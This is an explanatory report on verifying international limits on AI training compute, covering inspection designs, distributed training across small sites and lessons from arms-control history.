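All these methods work best when training and inference are clearly different activities. Reinforcement learning mixes them, because the model has to produce its own attempts at tasks, which is ordinary inference and takes most of the computing power. A treaty that permits inference but forbids large training runs could therefore permit most of the work that goes into a forbidden model. Reinforcement learning also creates a problem for Shavit's scheme, because a developer cannot commit in advance to data that the model has not yet generated.

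Inspectors could check the weights instead of the activity. Serving customers never changes the weights, so a treaty could require serving sites to run only registered models. Inspectors could compare snapshots from the chips with the registered weights, or regenerate some of the answers to check whether they came from the registered model. Shavit considers inference one of the simpler cases to verify. The training step that changes the weights is also hard to disguise, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that it makes training particularly recognisable.

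These checks assume that the whole process runs on declared chips. A state might produce the attempts at a declared site, as if for a customer, and change the weights at a hidden one. If the attempts took 80% of the computing, the hidden site would need only a fifth of the chips. But this split would not work very well, because the model should learn from its own latest attempts. The hidden site would have to keep sending new weights to the declared site, where they would no longer match the register. Over a 10-megabit link, each full copy would take about nine days, though an update that changed only a small part of the weights would be much quicker. If the declared site kept the old weights, the attempts would become less and less useful.

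The other reply is to count the attempts as training compute, as the MIRI draft does. Owners would then gain nothing by calling them inference, but they would have to record what each large batch of answers was for, and inspectors would have to confirm who received it. This seems manageable for a frontier run with millions of graded attempts. It would be much less reliable for a small change to an existing model, because the change needs few chips and can look like an ordinary customer's use on a busy day.

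### A design for rival states

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for MIRI, combines several of these ideas into one system for states that do not trust each other at all. The system would work with existing chips and, as far as possible, use parts already on sale. Cankaya wants it to be ready within weeks or months of a decision and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

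Suppose a customer sends a question to a monitored group of servers. A tap hashes the question and the answer along with all the other traffic. The developer and the inspectors both store the hashes, but only the developer keeps the text. The developer also lists which hashes belong to which job. If the inspectors randomly select that traffic months later, the developer has to load the original text, and anything else needed to repeat the calculation, onto computers in an isolated room inside its own data centre.

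The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the inspectors' side and one by a third party. Each system repeats the calculation and checks whether the work was permitted. A result leaves the room only if all three agree, and both sides receive the same short message. If the original answer does not match the repeated calculation, either the declared model did not produce it or there was a technical fault.

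Telling accidental errors from cheating may be the hardest part in practice. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and a government caught cheating could blame such a fault. But if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors first and to agree on steps for investigating mismatches that those errors don't explain.

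Random checks still strongly deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, since it has to escape every one of them. Inspectors could also examine old records with better software, so a cheating state would have to evade methods that do not exist yet.

Another part of the proposal checks what is in the chips' memory. Inspectors would fill the memory with random data and then ask for samples of it under a tight time limit. If the data fills the whole memory, there is no room for a partly trained model. The check would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its built-in disks. First experiments are under way.

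The proposal has large gaps, which Cankaya acknowledges by listing open questions throughout. Nobody has measured what traffic enters and leaves a large AI data centre, or how much of it a developer could explain by re-running its work. Inference can run on groups of a few hundred chips, but to check training, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle the far heavier traffic between its chips. A reply in the online discussion *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. That order would suit a treaty on the use of AI better than one that limits training, because an audit of a finished model comes too late to prevent the training.

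Other ways of keeping the developer's work confidential are less mature. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that lets inspectors confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. It could replace the isolated room, but in 2023 Shavit found such methods far too slow for large training runs, and Cankaya still treats them as a second choice, to be used once they improve.

### How soon it could work

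The most optimistic large study is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its summary rates such rules as unverifiable at the time of writing and verifiable after five years of work.

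One way to do this is for states to install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in their data centres. They would also build a data centre whose equipment and software both sides have checked, and use it to analyse the confidential records. This mutually verified data centre would play the same role as Shavit's trusted cluster.

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods could quickly reduce the compute needed. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover in detail. Their conclusion therefore does not rely on large data centres remaining necessary or on a military exemption, but it does require money, several years of engineering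 and governments willing to let foreign devices into their data centres. It excludes AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which they expect to remain very difficult to verify.

Other researchers agree about the direction but stress how much work remains. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of methods needed years of development. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expected that states could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers made substantial progress.

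The experiments of 2026 are part of that progress. Researchers can now recognise training on a single chip, and they know roughly how little a power meter can prove by itself. But the gateway has been designed but not built, there is still no way to prove that a transcript is genuine, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype of a system that would let several states jointly approve the start of a training run. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's proposal, also stresses that many pieces need extensive work. "Within a few years" looks believable as an engineering estimate if a government pays for the work, but an agreement signed in December 2026 would have to begin with cruder methods.

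Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could work permanently at the largest sites, watch technicians connect the machines and read the code before a run, as the MIRI draft proposes. This would need no new technology, but it would expose far more of the developer's work.

### Switching the chips off

If the parties cannot agree on such access, they can still switch off the chips whose work nobody can check. It is much easier to verify that chips are off than that they are being used only as permitted. In the energy calculation above, most of the room for hidden work comes from uncertainty about the declared work. A site that declares no computing doesn't have this uncertainty, so any substantial power use needs an explanation other than computing.

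Inspectors should cut and meter the supply to the racks separately from the rest of the building. The example cluster needs about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, so if the building still drew 1 megawatt for lighting and other equipment, about 700 working chips could be hidden within that load, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 40 days. Seals on the racks and cameras at the doors would show whether anyone had reconnected the chips or carried them away. If the chips have to keep some power, a current probe could help check that they are idle. Kimpson's monitor recognised idling as a permitted state and raised only one alarm in more than eight hours of idling.

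Switching off 100,000 H100s would cost their owners about $6.6 million a day in rent, at $2.74 an hour per chip, and customers would lose the services that run on them. The parties could reduce these losses by switching off only the chips that lack monitoring devices, which would give owners a strong reason to accept the devices. They could also leave small groups of chips running for customers and remove the cables between the groups.

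Switched-off chips still work. If a government expelled the inspectors and restored the power, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and 10^25 in three days.

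## Training spread across many small sites

Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, draw only about 22 kilowatts and are easy to hide. At 40% utilisation, one such group would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. But an operator who could link hundreds of these groups to train one model would have the computing power of a large cluster without its visible signs. Slow connections between sites used to make this method, called distributed training, impractical.

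### Why training stays in one place

In a large training run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through a different part of the data. The groups then average their corrections to the weights so that the copies stay identical. For the example model with 1 trillion parameters, one set of corrections is 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second line would take almost four and a half hours.

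Inside a cluster, the exchange takes well under a second because it uses thousands of fast links at once. If 1,000 chips share one copy of the model, each sends only 2 gigabytes, which takes 0.04 seconds at 400 gigabits a second.

A full run needs hundreds of thousands of these exchanges. DeepSeek trained V3 with up to 63 million tokens per update, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that rate, the example run of 20 trillion tokens would need about 317,000 updates, and sending them over a 1-gigabit line would take 160 years. The chips also have to wait for one another. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that one slow or failed device can stall an ordinary run.

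### Fewer and smaller updates

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange updates. Its developers used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Other methods compress the updates by sending only the largest changes, in rounded form, and saving the rest for later.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Covenant-72B* (2026). Their sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them to 1/146 of the size they would have at four bytes per parameter. The same compression would shrink an update for the trillion-parameter model to about 27 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under four minutes.

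Developers can also split the model itself, so that each site holds only some of its layers. This lets small computers take part, but they have to exchange data far more often. In the system Avraham and colleagues built, no participant ever has the complete weights, so inspectors who seized one site would not find the whole model there.

These savings make training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average performs worse than a model trained in one place. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one. A few well-connected sites lose very little efficiency. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. In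 Google's experiments, models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

### Large campuses linked by fibre

Kryś and colleagues' *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link several large clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. Companies already link clusters. Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart, to work as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse Wonder model on an Ohio cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings.

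Companies would spread training across many sites mainly because a single place may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get enough power for it, because it is simpler to run.

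Linked campuses should not make a treaty much harder to enforce. The smallest of the 23 sites would have 300 megawatts of power, about twice as much as the example cluster of 100,000 H100s, so satellites could find every site. But the treaty would have to count linked sites as one cluster, as the American rule on rented chips already does.

### The record over the internet

The table lists some of the largest public attempts to train models across small sites connected by the internet. The FLOP figures for Consilience, Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B come from the rule of thumb for training compute.

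| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 70 contributors, normally with at least eight B200s each |
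| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributed computers, mostly with consumer chips |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 chips in five data centres |

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, appears to have used the most compute of any model trained across many small sites. Lidin and colleagues found it about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as many tokens. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

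Parameter counts are a poor guide to these projects. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes the training run as a test of whether the system works, and the developers stopped it after two days to save money. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 and has begun to retrain it in public.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used by distributed training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the public runs of 2026 have fallen behind the 20-fold trend. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience. The network that trained Covenant-72B then turned to a model with 10 billion parameters, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I*.

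Epoch AI thinks a limited supply of chips will hold back training over the internet more than slow connections will. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on its members' computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI therefore doubts that internet projects will reach the frontier this decade.

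A treaty body could also find such projects easily, because they recruit in public. Each Covenant-72B contributor normally had the equivalent of at least 18 H100s, enough to require registration under the MIRI draft. A secret network could not invite strangers to join, so its operator would have to obtain all the chips.

### A secret network of unregistered sites

Robi Rahman of MIRI studied this possibility in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The draft agreement already forbids such a network, because it counts chips working on the same task as one cluster. But an operator could keep every site at or below 16 H100s, and if inspectors found a site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network.

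Rahman built a simulator based on published experiments. It assumes that each site has an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection and that the operator can train for about two years. The time limit comes from a simple argument. A run is too long if someone who starts later, with better chips, better methods and more money, would finish first. The longest sensible run is therefore about

1 / (growth rate of chip efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

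At today's rates, this gives four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty the three would grow by only 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives 740 days, or about two years. A treaty that slows AI progress would also make slow, secret training more worthwhile.

The table shows the cheapest networks that the simulator found. In all but one of them, the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which makes them twice as fast as in the five-year estimate above. The first column already deducts the losses from splitting the work. The last column shows how much compute a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

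| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft's limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
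| 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column rises slowly because small sites have little memory, which forces the operator to train a smaller model on far more data than is ideal for that much compute. These figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as those at the frontier. The $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one trained in a single cluster with GPT-4's compute, which is a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's. Rahman considers this measure too harsh on models trained on moderately more data than ideal, which developers often prefer because they are cheaper to run. But the model in the last row would be trained on 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

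The estimates for large networks are also uncertain. The simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolates to as many as 250 times that number. Covenant-72B did better than some of the simulator's cautious assumptions. But Rahman also assumes that the operator has all the data it needs and can keep the network secret for two years. Finishing the same run in six months would take at least four times as many sites.

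### A limit on memory

MIRI's original draft based registration on a site's computing speed alone. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could have three times as much memory as 16 H100s and stay unregistered. Rahman proposes also requiring owners to register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI added this rule to its draft in April 2026, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The rule would affect few ordinary users, since a typical eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes.

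Rahman estimates that the rule would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. He also estimates that the operator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. The last two estimates are unlikely to describe the same network. Five times 34 sites is 170, which would cost $136 million at the study's price of about $0.8 million for a site with 16 H100s, while a 50% increase brings the cost to only $46 million. The fivefold figure probably compares models of equal quality, while the 50% figure probably compares training runs of equal size.

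According to Rahman's figures, the rule would raise costs only for the mid-sized runs in the table. The cheapest sites for the smallest run and the two largest already have no more than 1,280 gigabytes.

### Chips, money and people

Limiting internet speeds would be effective if anyone could enforce it. At 10 megabits a second, the cost of a 10^25 training run would rise from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments would have to slow down ordinary households, while an operator with expensive chips could easily pay for a better line. Monitoring internet traffic would be even less useful, because a site needs less than 40 megabits a second, the traffic is encrypted, and its pattern is easy to disguise.

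Rahman considers chip tracking much more promising, because a distributed run wastes computing power and so needs more chips. Tracking works best against large networks. The 10^26 run would take about 75,000 H100s, but the 10^25 run would take only 544 chips of similar speed, far fewer than the million or so chips whose owners nobody knows. The 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global smuggling case could fill 111 sites.

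Auditors could look for the purchases instead. Banks already search for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and auditors could search for buyers who split up orders for chips, servers and cooling units in the same way. Rahman expects auditors to notice purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars by private companies in market economies. A government, however, could hide the spending in its defence budget.

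A large network also needs many people to install and repair it, and whistleblower rewards would give each of them a reason to report it. Meta recorded about one fault per 50,000 chip-hours when training Llama 3. At that rate, the 10^26 network would have a fault every 40 minutes across its 4,706 sites. If each technician looked after 20 sites, the network would need about 235 technicians. Assuming, as before, that each has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is 69%. The 10^25 network would need only two technicians, with a 1% chance that at least one reports it. MIRI is probably right that nobody could keep tens of thousands of sites secret, but the forbidden runs in Rahman's table need far fewer sites.

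Challenge inspections could start from one suspicious site, whose equipment or records might lead inspectors to the others. With newer training methods, a run can continue after losing some sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. Rahman rates inspections as moderately effective against both private groups and states, and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not very effective against states.

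### What is plausible now

A small company could probably carry out a secret training run of 10^24 FLOP today with two sites, about $1.6 million and a few people. The largest public run has already reached half that size. Registering clusters is therefore not enough on its own to enforce the MIRI draft's strictest limit.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 20 times larger than any yet done over the internet. A well-funded company or a state could plausibly do it with tens of millions of dollars and perhaps a few dozen people. A state might not bother to split the run across sites, because a single hidden building with 1,000 H100s could finish it in about 290 days, and satellites would probably miss the building. Distributed training is more useful to a private group, which cannot stop the police from searching a suspicious building and would not want to lose everything in one raid.

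Only a state or one of the largest companies could afford the network for a distributed training run above 10^26 FLOP, and the resulting model would be poor for what it cost. Distributed training over the internet therefore does little to weaken the most lenient proposals, which forbid runs above 10^27 FLOP.

Post-training is a more serious gap, because an operator can start from an open-weight model and skip pre-training. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites, since they can produce attempts with a version of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 nodes in this way to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. Even without links to other sites, one unregistered group of 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months.

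## Why states accept or refuse inspection

Satellites can photograph a country's data centres without its consent. But inspectors need the government's permission to count the chips inside, tap the cables or search a suspicious building, and governments have seldom given it.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states refuse inspections when an arms agreement could give both sides the same balance of power for less money than an arms race. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. That explanation is incomplete because a state can show that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in.

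States may refuse inspection because inspectors learn too much. An inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons can also work out how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to make the inspected state open enough for others to detect cheating, but not so open that they gain a large military advantage.

### A range that may be empty

Coe and Vaynman express this in a model with one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the first state keeps the agreement if

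(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the state loses if the agreement ends, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side includes p because a new weapon soon becomes known, so a successful attempt also ends the agreement.

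Suppose p is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is then 7, so d has to be at least 0.63, meaning that at least 63% of attempts must be detected. The parties need no inspectors if satellites and spies already detect that many. If satellites and spies detect only 30%, inspectors have to raise the rate to 63%.

More access for inspectors also helps the inspecting state in a future war or arms race. Beyond some level of inspection, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If that level is 0.8, the parties can settle on any level between 0.63 and 0.8. If it is 0.5, no level meets both the minimum of 0.63 and the maximum of 0.5, and the agreement fails even though both sides would have gained from it.

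Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a workable agreement would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would notice a violation at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, so neither side would risk anything by signing.

Inspections can reveal far more than whether a state is complying, and Iraq in the 1990s shows what can follow. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid weapons and protected him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. AI inspectors could make the same mistake if a government closed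 a data centre to them because its intelligence service worked there.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers would almost certainly notice a battleship during the years it took to build. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how few weapons Britain had in stock.

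The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the spending better-designed inspections could have prevented, because the rivals also had other reasons to arm.

### Two scales for a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this problem worse. It rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and therefore how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across. Some technologies changed over time, so the ratings cover 29 cases.

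| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships. Many agreements, often without inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear material. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections where needed | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

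Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Space weapons moved into it during the 1970s, when satellites became common in both military and civilian life and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that information disclosed in inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

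By contrast, long-range missiles became easier to limit. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the missiles. Both probably mattered, because satellites could distinguish missiles from space rockets only if the two looked different.

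This history is encouraging for AI, because governments can influence how companies build data centres. For example, a site that serves customers could be built with slow links between small groups of chips, which would distinguish it from a training site.

Without such changes, a frontier data centre falls in the dead zone. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and strategy, points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A limit on training compute has one advantage over a ban on military AI, because inspectors don't need to know what a model is for. They only have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing, and how hard that is depends on which part of the treaty they are checking.

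| What inspectors check | Can they tell permitted from forbidden? | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Output of AI chip factories | Yes, by counting chips | Trade secrets of a few companies |
| Large data centres, from outside | They can usually recognise the site, but not its workload | Little that satellites do not already show |
| Chips inside a declared site | Yes, by counting and checking connections | The site's layout and the state's total capacity |
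| What the chips compute | Only with records or sensors that are still in development | Training methods, customers' data, intelligence work |
| Copies of finished models | No | Anything stored on the state's computers |

States should therefore find it easiest to agree on counting chips and hardest to agree on searching for copies of a model. These placements are rough. Vaynman and Volpe's are too, because they rated each technology only as high or low and had just two cases in one of their four groups.

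The risks of inspection also differ between countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a secretive government more than an open one, because less is publicly known about it. Most large American data centres belong to companies, and researchers have published their locations and estimated capacity, so China might reveal more than the United States by accepting the same inspections. But American laboratories are ahead, so they would have more valuable methods to lose.

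### What states let inspectors count

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

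If five of 50 unexplained tremors in a year were tests, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 28% chance of including at least one test, and seven visits would have a 55% chance. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers of visits were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and no technical expert had derived either. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections. Seismology has improved greatly since then, but the complete ban that states negotiated in 1996 is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

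The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on missile inspections after the proposed inspections were narrowed. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round, the United States proposed permanent monitoring of a single factory, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the remaining risk acceptable and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

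Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

The later START treaties, which limited long-range weapons, relied on similar compromises. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors saw only how many there were. If one missile in ten had carried too many warheads, ten such counts would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile.

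Inspections under New START depended on relations between the United States and Russia. They stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no standing system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union, one of its first members, ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Compliance is hard to check because the same equipment can have civilian and military uses. War on the Rocks gives the example of the fermenter, a tank that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Negotiators later tried to add inspections.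 Both the technology and politics made agreement harder, and the talks failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls.

Nuclear material is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or the core of a bomb. Yet states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because the nuclear industry is isolated, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's army or the rest of its economy. West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack.

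Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material and compare the results with the owner's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility.

Compute accounting would do the same with chip-hours, but inspections would put more secrets at risk than nuclear inspections do. Data centres serve much more of the ordinary economy than enrichment plants do, so inspectors would have many more opportunities to learn things unrelated to the treaty.

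### States as inspectors, or an institution

INF inspectors worked for the other party to the treaty, while IAEA inspectors work for an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared the two arrangements using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms, such as inspections and monitoring systems, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

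One study found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA, for example, keeps cameras and seals at declared sites, and the organisation for the 1996 nuclear test ban has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. Counting each mechanism once, institutional inspectors carried out 47.4% of inspections in multilateral treaties but only 4.9% in bilateral ones. All ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring come from bilateral treaties.

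One proposal for AI is a new institution that would continuously monitor chips, electricity and cloud services and automatically send inspectors when readings were unusual. Its proponents argue that states seldom request a challenge inspection of a suspect with a powerful protector, so a system that waited for an accusation might never act.

The eightfold difference describes how states designed past treaties and does not show that remote monitoring worked better. Institutions also tend to handle different problems. A permanent camera is useful at a reactor that runs for decades, while two states counting missiles may need only occasional visits. The study came out of a two-day research event and does not separate these explanations. Its result still fits what an AI treaty would need, because a forbidden training run could start and finish between annual visits.

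Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect difficulty recruiting inspectors. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. But money alone need not prevent a treaty. Even if they were paid as much as those engineers, the 380 inspectors that Shavit's method would need for a limit of 10^25 FLOP would cost $190 million to $1.1 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for one large data centre. Many of the inspectors would only have to check serial numbers and seals.

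### Better monitoring also reveals more

With advances in monitoring, a sensor can replace an inspector who walks around and looks at everything. War on the Rocks argues that this only partly protects secrets, because software that is better at finding a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from permitted data.

The article considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Neither would have to stop developing AI. Even so, a series of brief reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faults could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. These reports and records, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases, could show when a new model was due or how fast a state could mobilise its chips. The inspected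 state also has to consider what future software might infer from data the other side has stored.

If the parties respond by sharing less, more doubt remains about compliance. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand more access, which would reveal more secrets. War on the Rocks calls this cycle the main difficulty in verifying AI agreements.

The technical response is to separate evidence of compliance from all other information before it leaves the site. The article calls this "filterability" and adds that the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. The INF sensor filtered information this way for missiles. The hashes and isolated computer rooms described earlier would do the same for AI by giving inspectors a short answer instead of the underlying data.

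A yes-or-no answer reveals very little. If inspectors received one a month for each of the 96 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, they would get 1,152 bits a year, less than the text of this paragraph. No software could reconstruct a training method from that. But a real treaty would disclose more, including the number and location of chips and the details of any dispute. The filter would also have to withstand attacks by a state's intelligence service, and whether one can is still conjecture, according to War on the Rocks.

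Filtering can therefore make more inspections acceptable, but probably not at every site. A government might accept a filter in its commercial data centres but exclude its military ones, just as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran largely excluded military sites. Coe and Vaynman argue that even incomplete monitoring can support an agreement. For AI, that depends on how much computing power the excluded sites contain, since a large military cluster could carry out a forbidden training run.

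### Fear of losing control, hope of a decisive lead

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that enforcement becomes relevant only once both sides are open to a deal. For AI, whether governments are open to one depends largely on two beliefs. If both governments fear that nobody will be able to control the most capable models, each gains when the other slows down. If one of them expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, an agreement would require it to give up its chance at that dominance.

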